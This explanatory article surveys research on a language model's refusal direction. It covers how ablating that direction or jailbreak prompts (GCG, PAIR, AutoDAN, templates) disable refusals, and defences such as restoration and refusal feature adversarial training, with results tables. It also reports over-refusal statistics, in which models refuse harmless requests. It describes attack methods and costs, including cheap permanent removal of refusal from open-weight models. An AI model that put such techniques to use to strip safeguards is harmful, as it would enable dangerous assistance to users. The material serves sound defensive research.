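# Defences against jailbreaks that suppress a language model's refusal direction

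## What the refusal direction is and how it can be removed or restored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on conversations, and part of that training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a guide to identity theft. A jailbreak is a prompt or other input that gets the model to comply anyway. Jailbreaks vary widely, but many of them weaken an internal signal that normally accompanies refusal, which researchers call the refusal direction. Since 2024, researchers have developed defences based on this signal. Some train the model to refuse even when the signal is gone, or train it so that its processing of harmful material breaks down. Others restore the signal while the model is writing, or monitor the model's internal activity for traces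 of an attack.

### Finding the direction

For every token it reads or writes, the network keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector and adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. If $h^{(l)}$ is the vector after layer $l$, then

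$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the feed-forward output. The value of the vector at a particular layer and token is an activation. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, so that the strength of a concept is the distance the activation extends along its direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested this idea on refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

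$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They repeated this difference-in-means calculation at every layer and at every token of the fixed template text that follows the user's instruction, where the model has read the whole request but has not yet begun to answer. This gave them a pool of candidate vectors. They kept the one that, on a separate validation set, best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

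"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports a refusal direction in all 13 open chat models tested, which came from five model families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When the direction was removed at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions began to answer them. Adding the direction at a single layer made models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

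Papers compute the refusal direction in slightly different ways, so the term may refer to slightly different vectors. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, compute a separate direction for each layer from 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions, whereas Arditi and colleagues pick one vector and use it throughout the model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which applies the method to the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones.

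### Ablation and restoration

The formulas for removing and restoring the signal need only the direction of $r$, so the first step is to scale it to length one: $\hat r = r / \lVert r \rVert$. The projection of an activation $h$ onto this unit vector is the single number $\hat r^{\top} h$, which measures how much of the refusal signal the activation contains. Multiplying that number by $\hat r$ gives the component of $h$ along the direction, and subtracting the component erases it:

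$$h' = h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r$$

This is ablation as Arditi and colleagues defined it. It sets the projection to zero, which is a sensible target only if harmless requests sit near zero too. For Gemma 2B they roughly do. For Llama-3-8B Yu and colleagues found that they do not, so zeroing the projection puts the activation somewhere it would not normally go. The model may then keep refusing, or its output may degrade. Their version adds a term that returns the projection to its average on harmless requests, written here as $c_{\text{harmless}}$:

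$$h' = h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r + c_{\text{harmless}}\,\hat r$$

Restoration is the same formula with a different constant. It takes the activation that a jailbreak prompt produces and resets the projection to the level that plain harmful requests produce:

$$h' = h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r + c_{\text{harmful}}\,\hat r$$

Ideally, $c_{\text{harmful}}$ would be the value for the request that the jailbreak disguises. Yu and colleagues approximate it with a fixed value, the average over many plain harmful requests.

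Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same in two. Let the unit direction be (0.6, 0.8), and let a harmful request produce the activation (5, 5). The projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the component along the direction is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6). If harmless requests average 1 along the direction, ablation then adds back (0.6, 0.8), giving (1.4, 0.2). Suppose instead that a jailbreak cuts the projection from 7 to 2 and changes nothing else, which puts the activation at (2, 1). Restoration adds the missing 5 units along the direction, 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and returns the activation to (5, 5).

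| State of the activation | Vector | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Component removed | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Ablated to the harmless average | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |
| Same request under a jailbreak | (2, 1) | 2 |
| After restoration | (5, 5) | 7 |

The example makes restoration look more complete than it would be against a real jailbreak. A real jailbreak changes the text of the prompt, so it also moves the activation in directions perpendicular to $\hat r$, and restoration does not undo those changes.

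A more practical difficulty is that a defender does not know in advance which prompts are jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues applied restoration only to prompts they had already confirmed as successful attacks. If the formula were applied to every prompt, it would also raise a harmless request's component from 1 to 7, which is roughly what Arditi and colleagues did to the yoga question. General ability seems to survive. When Yu and colleagues held the component at its harmful level on three models, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by less than one point. But exam questions are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would get needless refusals.

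### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues presented their result as proof that such a direction exists, but left open whether it represents refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger". *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of by averaging. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, the search found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. *Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different tokens, and showed that one can change without the other. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful, which leaves a signal for a detector to use.

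Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons, among them hate speech, missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. This suggests that defenders will not eliminate over-refusal by choosing a better direction. Removal was more selective. When the safety direction was removed, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were human.

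The geometry of refusal also depends on how developers train refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found no usable difference-in-means direction in the base checkpoint it examined, though it does not rule out other refusal mechanisms there. It also reports that training on refusals with varied openings can weaken the ablation attack. The single direction therefore seems to be at least partly a product of repetitive refusal training, and developers may be able to change it.

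### Jailbreaks and what the attacker can see

Five kinds of jailbreak account for most of the tests of these defences.

- Optimised suffixes are strings, usually meaningless to a human reader, that software tunes and the attacker appends to the request; GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is the standard example.
- In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies.
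- AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- Human templates are hand-written wrappers, often built on a fictional persona, that fit around any request.
- With a prefilled answer, the attacker supplies the opening of the model's reply and the model continues from there.

These attacks differ in the computing time and access they need. GCG needs the model's weights, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it takes about 20 minutes per prompt on an A100 graphics processor against a model with 7 billion parameters. Its suffixes can also work on models whose weights the attacker has never seen, which is why *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes them among the threats to a closed model. PAIR needs only a conversation with the target. Prefilling an answer requires an interface that lets users write part of the reply, so *SoK* (2026), a survey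 of jailbreak robustness, excludes it as more than prompting.

Nearly all published tests give the attacker one of three levels of access. With prompts only, the attacker sends text and reads the replies, including refusals, and may practise on a different model first. With prompts plus scores, the attacker also sees numbers, such as token probabilities or a detector's rating of each input, and so can tell whether a failed attempt came close. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) counts this level as black-box access, while *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls it grey-box. Full access, or white-box access, means the attacker has the weights and can read and alter the activations.

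Ablating the refusal direction requires full access to the model, so users of a hosted model can only try to suppress it through their prompts. Models with downloadable weights are much harder to defend. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues estimated that permanently disabling refusal in a 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than $5 of computing. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can also leave out any steering or detection that the developer added around it. Only defences trained into the weights remain, and further fine-tuning may undo those too.

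An attacker may know which defence a model uses without having access to the defence's internals. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) take the realistic case to be an attacker who knows which defence the developer has deployed and redesigns the attack to evade it. In their harsher test, the attacker also has full access to the defence's internals. A defence that stops every standard attack may not have been tested against either kind of adaptive attack. If so, its score shows only that attacks designed for an undefended model fail against a defended one.

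### Measuring attacks and over-refusal

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, with $N$ attack prompts $x_i$ aimed at a harmful behaviour $y$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Nearly everything turns on the judge. Early papers searched the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", a method that misclassifies a reply that apologises and then complies. With judges of that sort, Mazeika and colleagues found, merely changing the number of tokens the model generates could shift the rate by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and fine-tuned a Llama 2 model as the judge. It counts any clear attempt at the harmful task as a success,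 even an incompetent one, so the rate measures willingness and not danger.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, also affects the measured success rate. When Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B, they recorded a success rate of 22.6% with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Rates from different papers are hard to compare unless the judge, the prompts and the system prompt all match.

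Two collections supply most of the harmful requests. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced GCG, contains 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. HarmBench (2024) contains 510 behaviours, of which 110 involve images. The other 400 are text behaviours, made up of 200 standard requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text and 100 requests that come with a passage of context. Papers often use only part of a collection. Yu and colleagues used the 200 standard requests, and Arditi and colleagues used the 159 standard requests in the test split. The requests also vary in how much harm an answer could do. One of the HarmBench authors spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 behaviours from each of several sets, and found answers to half of the AdvBench sample but to none of the sampled HarmBench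 requests that come with context.

A model that refused everything would score 0% on both collections, so evaluating a defence also requires measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They graded replies by hand and counted partial refusals, in which the model both objects and answers, separately from full ones. Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Yu and colleagues (2024) found that the newer Llama-3-8B complied with 97.2% of 100 XSTest prompts, though they used automatic judges instead of human ones. For a detector, the counterpart of over-refusal is the false positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs that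 it flags.

XSTest prompts are deliberately odd, and questions such as how to kill a Python process are much rarer in ordinary use, which WildChat represents more closely. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record the conversations, and collected about a million of them, with over 2.5 million turns. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but its later months contain large, irregular spikes in traffic, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) discards everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of them. Some of the conversations are jailbreak attempts, and *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) removed those tagged as adversarial or explicit before sampling. Anyone who uses WildChat as a set of harmless requests has to filter it in a similar way, and the resulting false positive rate depends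 partly on how strict the filter is.

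## Evidence that jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction

Ablation shows what happens when an experimenter removes the refusal signal. Separate experiments are needed to show that jailbreak prompts weaken the same signal, and that they work because they do so. Yu and colleagues ran the most direct of these in 2024, on three models that are now old: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Work from 2025 and 2026 has both supported and complicated their account.

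### The direction of the shift

Yu and colleagues attacked each model with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human templates, using 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. For each attack they kept only the requests on which it succeeded. They then took the activation for each plain request $x_i$ and for its jailbroken version $A(x_i)$, and averaged the difference at each layer:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(A(x_i)) - h(x_i)\big]$$

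If an attack suppresses refusal, this shift $s$ should point roughly opposite to the refusal direction $r$, which can be measured by the cosine similarity between $s$ and $-r$. This similarity was well above chance for all four attacks on all three models. Yu and colleagues estimated the chance level by randomly splitting their harmful and harmless prompts into two groups and using the difference between the group averages in place of $r$.

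The cosine measures the direction in which the activation moved, but not how much of its refusal component it lost. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a jailbreak moved the activation from (5, 5) to (2, 1), straight back along the refusal direction, which gives a cosine of 1. A jailbreak that moved it to (6, −2) would reduce the projection onto the refusal direction to the same value, 2, but the cosine would be only 0.71 because the activation also moved sideways.

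A high cosine also does not show that the shift caused the harmful answer. A model that is about to comply may have similar activations whatever made it comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, arguing that jailbreaks may resemble harmless prompts at this point in the text simply because the model accepts both. Yu and colleagues measured only successful attacks, so their cosines cannot rule this out. A high cosine is therefore a reason to test a defence that protects that direction, but it does not predict that the defence will work.

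### Restoring the component

Yu and colleagues next tested whether this suppression causes the jailbreaks to succeed. They reran the successful jailbreaks while restoring the refusal direction at every layer. Attack success fell sharply for all four attacks on all three models. They plot the rates without giving exact values, and describe the attacks as effectively disabled.

Restoring the component along the refusal direction provides causal evidence because the prompt stays the same and only the component changes. If the jailbreak had worked in some other way and lowered the component only as a side effect, the model should have kept giving harmful answers after the component was restored.

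Restoring the component probably does not stop jailbreaks by making the model refuse everything. Yu and colleagues held the component at its harmful level and ran MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that a judge model marks out of ten. Llama's score went from 7.24 to 7.07, Mistral's from 7.02 to 6.97 and Gemma's from 6.60 to 6.74. A model that refused most questions would have scored far lower. This result is hard to reconcile with the refusals that Arditi and colleagues produced on harmless instructions, though a difference in the strength of the interventions may explain it.

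Based on this result, a defence that keeps this one component high should stop the four attacks in their standard form. The result is much weaker evidence about adaptive attacks, because every prompt in the experiment came from an attack on an undefended model. An attacker who knows about the defence could look for prompts that get a harmful answer while the component stays high.

### Is ablation the worst case?

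Yu and colleagues also claim that ablation approximates the worst-case perturbation, which is the change to the activations, within some size limit, that does most to turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Searching for the true worst case takes a lot of computation, while ablation takes very little. The claim is therefore part of their argument for refusal feature adversarial training, which uses ablation as a substitute for real attacks.

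To test it, they gave each perturbation a "safety score", meant to be high when the model favours a refusal over a compliant answer. But the printed formula divides the log-likelihood of the refusal by that of the compliant answer, and since both are negative, the ratio rises as refusal becomes less likely. The formula also adds the refusal direction, although it should subtract it to match their argument. The test makes sense only if the printed signs are mistakes.

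For each HarmBench request that the model refused when asked directly, the refusal direction and 99 random vectors, all of length one, were ranked by the score. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging.

This is a weak test. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector in it is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Its typical cosine with the true worst-case direction would be about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, and the best of 99 random vectors would reach about 0.04. If the damage depends mainly on that cosine, a vector with a cosine of 0.1 would beat all 99 and still be nearly perpendicular to the worst case. Yu and colleagues did not make the more informative comparison with vectors found by optimisation.

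The attack results support the weaker claim that ablation is a harsher test than the prompt attacks tried. On the undefended models, ablation succeeded on 53.3% of requests for Llama, 85.6% for Mistral and 92.8% for Gemma, averaged over three judges. The strongest of the four prompt attacks on each model reached 29.9%, 77.4% and 61.4%, respectively. A model that still refuses under ablation has a good chance of withstanding the prompt attacks, but it may fail against a perturbation that a proper search would find.

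### Twelve models and their different weaknesses

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablation experiment on twelve models with 1 billion parameters each. The researchers pretrained three models separately on the same data, then made four versions of each through separate safety training runs. They sampled 20 responses to every prompt and used a judge model, WildGuard, to count how many were not refusals.

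| Prompts | Not refused before ablation | Not refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 26.4% | 94.1% |
| Harmful requests inside a jailbreak | 48.9% | 96.3% |

In three of the models, removing a random direction instead changed the compliance rate on plain requests by at most 2.5 percentage points. The second row matters more for defenders because it shows that the jailbreaks suppressed the signal only partly. They left about half of the refusals in place, and ablation then removed nearly all of those. The jailbreaks probably left even more refusals in place than the table suggests, because Chang and colleagues checked WildGuard against human labels and found that it often mistakes refusals of jailbreak prompts for compliance. Their correction puts these models' compliance rate before ablation at roughly 27% to 30%.

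The models also differed in which jailbreaks broke them. Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly the same weaknesses, with a correlation of about 0.98 across prompts. For models from different runs the correlation was about 0.81. Chang and colleagues asked how much of this gap came from the refusal direction. They took a model $M$ and a model $O$ from another run, and on each prompt set $M$'s projection to the value $O$ had on that prompt, after putting both on a common scale. If $M'$ is the edited model, $T$ is a model from the same run as $M$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two models' weaknesses, the share of the gap that the edit closed is

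$$\frac{\rho(M', O) - \rho(M, O)}{\rho(M, T) - \rho(M, O)}$$

The share averaged 0.492 over 12 pairings. When the researchers assigned $O$'s values to the wrong prompts, it fell to −1.229, so the edited model resembled $O$ less than before the edit. This control makes the experiment more precise than restoration because it shows that the effect depends on each prompt getting its own value, not just on a general push towards or away from refusal.

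A single number per prompt therefore accounts for about half of the difference in which jailbreaks succeed against two such models, at least at the layer and token that Chang and colleagues edited. The same edit at an earlier layer and a neighbouring token closed only 0.029 of the gap, so the one-half figure is specific to one layer and token in one set of 1-billion-parameter models. It does not establish the refusal direction's total contribution.

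In one of the models, the researchers also raised or lowered the projection onto the refusal direction by the same amount on every jailbreak prompt. When they lowered it by two standard deviations, 74.1% of responses were not refusals, compared with 48.4% when they left it unchanged and 21.4% when they raised it by two standard deviations. This steady decline suggests that a defence which only partly restores the projection will give partial protection, and that there is no level at which jailbreaks suddenly stop working.

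A defender also has to find the right refusal direction for each model. Directions from the same pretraining run were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.947, but those from different runs were nearly perpendicular, at −0.021. Ablating another run's direction did almost nothing unless the researchers first rotated it to match the target model. A developer who pretrains a new model, even on the same data, will probably have to compute the direction again.

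### Several refusal directions

Part of what a single direction misses may lie in other refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, define a cone of refusal directions as

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n : \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \text{not all zero}\}$$

Here $b_1$ to $b_n$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Removing any direction in the cone should make the model answer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, though the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as its dimension grew.

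The directions in a cone may not be separate refusal mechanisms. Two directions can be perpendicular at one layer and still interact, because later layers compute new activations from earlier ones. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a direction perpendicular to the usual difference-in-means direction, the usual one also weakened in later layers. They therefore used a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the other's strength unchanged throughout the network. Several refusal directions met this test, although each new one tended to be less effective than the last.

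In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these independent directions together produced a higher attack success rate than ablating the difference-in-means direction, so the latter is not the worst case for that model. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase.

Attackers can also weaken these directions through a prompt. With full access to the model, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes that greatly weakened one independent direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A defence that monitors or restores only the usual direction could miss such an attack. The number of distinct mechanisms remains uncertain. The researchers trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have limited the variety they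 found.

The directions still have much in common. Joad and colleagues built one direction from a mixture of all 11 of their refusal categories, and ablating it reduced refusals broadly across categories and models. Protecting one well-chosen direction may therefore preserve much of a model's ordinary refusal behaviour, but leave gaps that an attacker could find by searching.

One response is to train a model so that several different directions can each enforce refusal, as *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Prompt jailbreaks reduced the activations' cosine similarity with five trained directions by 10% to 58%, but no attack suppressed all the directions at once. The suffix experiment on Gemma suggests a harder test, in which the attacker targets all the directions together.

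### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template text after it. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction still resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the template they resembled those for requests that the model accepts. Refusal seems to form largely in the template text. When the researchers left that text out, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

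They computed a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. To separate the two effects, they followed each harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm. The correct answer was "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the refusal direction makes a model decline without changing its assessment of the request.

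Optimised suffixes and hand-written templates generally reduced the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal often stayed high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. Yu and colleagues had described suppression as making malicious requests look more benign to the model, which seems to fit some persuasion attacks better than suffixes.

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. Among prompts that had jailbroken the three models, it caught 91% to 100% of suffix attacks but only 41.6% to 75% of persuasion attacks. It also wrongly flagged 0% to 21.5% of the XSTest requests that the models had needlessly refused. Fine-tuning the models on 50 to 400 harmful examples made them comply but left their harmfulness scores almost unchanged. None of these tests used a prompt designed to evade the detector.

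Chang and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the same position and found that in 71 of 75 pretraining runs it mostly tracked which token ended the instruction. In their data, 84% of harmful instructions ended in a word, against 19% of harmless ones, so the direction may have reflected punctuation. Punctuation would not easily explain the change from "No" to "Certainly" in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, but anyone building a detector from such a direction should match the endings of the harmful and harmless prompts.

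If the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, a defence that restores only the refusal direction should work best against suffixes and templates, where the model still recognises the harm but has mainly lost its tendency to refuse. The defence may also make the model refuse persuasion attacks, but it cannot rely on the model's assessment of harm to distinguish these disguised requests from harmless ones, so the model may refuse both.

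## Refusal feature adversarial training

In 2024, Yu and colleagues proposed refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is missing. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to withstand the attack. In ReFAT, the attack consists of ablating the refusal direction. Unlike restoration, which requires intervening in the activations every time the model runs, ReFAT changes only the weights, so the finished model runs without ablation or extra software.

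### The training procedure

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They added 150 XSTest prompts, with Llama-3-8B's own responses as the target answers. Training repeats these steps:

1. At every fourth training step, sample 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and use the current model's activations on them to recompute the refusal direction at each layer.
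2. Draw a batch of harmful and harmless training examples.
3. With probability 0.5, remove the refusal direction from the activations on the harmful requests. Leave the harmless requests alone.
4. Adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to refuse the harmful requests and more likely to answer the harmless ones.

Let $x$ be a request, $y$ its target answer, $p$ the probability of ablation and $P_\theta$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to an answer. The loss is then

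$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x, \text{ablated})\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The ablated term is the new part of the loss. It is computed with the usual refusal signal removed, so the model can make a refusal more likely only by relying on other signs of harm in its activations. The term for harmless prompts stops the model from learning to refuse everything.

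The refusal direction needs recomputing because training keeps changing the activations. A direction measured at the start could soon be out of date, and the model might then pass the test only because its refusal signal has shifted to a nearby direction.

Yu and colleagues chose the ablation probability from four values and the layers to ablate from four options, judging robustness on only 40 AdvBench requests. They ablated roughly the last three quarters of the layers. They stopped after one pass through the data because further training raised the average attack success rate.

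The paper is unclear about what "remove" means during training. Its formula subtracts the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which would lower every harmful request's projection by the same amount. But according to the text, training leaves the harmless average out of the ablation formula to save time, which implies setting the projection to zero. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmful average was 7 and the harmless average was 1. A harmful request with a projection of 9 would end up at 3 by subtraction and at 0 by ablation. Anyone reimplementing ReFAT has to choose between the two, and the choice could affect the resulting model.

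### Cost

Conventional adversarial training searches for the most damaging perturbation by gradient descent. Each step runs the model forward to measure the damage and backward to find a more damaging change. Two of the methods that Yu and colleagues compared with ReFAT work this way. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the model's input embeddings, and latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the residual stream. Each needs 11 forward and 11 backward passes per training step, which is what ten search steps and one training pass would take. R2D2, the HarmBench paper's method of training on GCG suffixes, needs 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes.

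Each ReFAT training step takes about 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass. The extra half pass recomputes the refusal direction, which involves running 64 requests every four steps. That averages 16 requests per step, or half a batch of 32. Yu and colleagues trained Gemma with a batch size of 8, so the same calculation gives two extra forward passes per step, and the saving there may be smaller than the table implies.

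Yu and colleagues say that CAT and LAT require about 10 times as much compute as ReFAT, and that R2D2 requires 1,700 times as much. The R2D2 figure counts only forward passes. If backward passes are included, the ratio is closer to 1,000.

The saving in actual training time may be much smaller. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) trained several defences on newer models and report that a run on an A100 took about 8 hours for ReFAT and 15 hours for LAT. These timings are a useful check on a count of passes, although the paper proposes a competing defence and promotes it mainly because it needs little compute. That defence edits the weights so that an attacker estimates the wrong refusal direction.

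### Results against standard attacks

Yu and colleagues tested the models on 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench. Three judge models scored the answers: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 2 and a StrongREJECT classifier. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged across the judges. Refusal training uses the same data as ReFAT but without ablation.

| Model and training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Ablation |
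|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | 53.3 |
| Refusal training | 4.91 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 50.8 |
| R2D2 | 4.77 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.30 | 6.27 | 43.9 |
| CAT | 7.39 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.77 | 7.98 | 36.5 |
| LAT | 3.25 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 7.60 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 10.4 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
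| Refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| R2D2 | 5.59 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
| CAT | 9.71 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
| ReFAT | 5.79 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| **Gemma-7B** | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| Refusal training | 5.10 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.90 | 44.2 |
| CAT | 4.35 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.10 | 9.35 | 64.4 |
| ReFAT | 5.17 | 11.6 | 8.75 | 6.54 | 9.90 | 18.8 |

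Some rows are missing because R2D2 had memory and stability problems on Gemma, and because the only LAT model in the comparison was a Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained and released.

The comparison with refusal training is the most informative because it isolates the effect of ablation. On Llama, refusal training left the success rates of GCG and PAIR almost unchanged, while ReFAT cut GCG's from 27.1% to 13.3% and PAIR's from 29.9% to 11.5%. The same pattern appears for GCG and PAIR on the other two models, so training with the refusal direction ablated seems to make a model harder to jailbreak through its prompt.

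Whether ReFAT outperforms the methods that need more compute depends on the model and the attack. On Llama, CAT (11.8% attack success rate) and LAT (9.06%) did better than ReFAT against GCG and slightly better against AutoDAN, but ReFAT did better against PAIR and human templates. On Mistral and Gemma, ReFAT had the lowest attack success rates for both GCG and PAIR.

ReFAT's clearest lead is against ablation, where attack success fell from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama. This is also the least surprising result, since the test closely resembles the training. When Yu and colleagues ablated the direction in the ReFAT-trained Llama, the model often began in a friendly tone, as if about to comply, and then declined the request or explained why it was harmful. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that LAT concentrates refusal in fewer dimensions, which makes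 a vector taken from the trained model's own activations more effective against it. This may explain LAT's weak result under ablation.

Some successful GCG attacks made the ReFAT-trained Llama answer in Italian or slang-heavy English. Yu and colleagues think the model was less likely to refuse when answering this way because the harmless instructions used to compute the refusal direction were written in a very different style. They suggest computing the direction from a wider range of languages and styles, but did not test this.

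None of the prompt attacks was designed against ReFAT. GCG and PAIR adapt their prompts to the target model, but the evaluation used their HarmBench settings, except that the open model Mixtral-8x7B replaced GPT-4 as PAIR's attacker. An adaptive attacker would look for prompts that defeat whatever the model now uses to refuse in place of the refusal direction.

### Over-refusal

Yu and colleagues measured compliance on 100 XSTest prompts and counted refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions, none of which a model should refuse.

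| Model and training | XSTest compliance (%) | MMLU refusals | MMLU score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 97.2 | 0 | 65.9 | 7.24 |
| Refusal training | 96.4 | 0 | 65.0 | 6.85 |
| R2D2 | 90.2 | 14 | 64.4 | 6.66 |
| CAT | 96.6 | 0 | 65.0 | 6.94 |
| LAT | 98.0 | not reported | 63.8 | 6.54 |
| ReFAT | 97.6 | 0 | 65.2 | 6.98 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 92.4 | 0 | 58.9 | 7.02 |
| Refusal training | 88.4 | 0 | 58.2 | 6.70 |
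| R2D2 | 80.0 | 10 | 57.2 | 6.97 |
| CAT | 83.6 | 11 | 57.6 | 6.85 |
| ReFAT | 88.4 | 2 | 58.2 | 6.94 |
| **Gemma-7B** | 89.2 | 0 | 52.0 | 6.60 |
| Refusal training | 88.4 | 4 | 52.4 | 6.46 |
| CAT | 87.9 | 15 | 50.9 | 6.50 |
| ReFAT | 88.7 | 6 | 52.4 | 6.53 |

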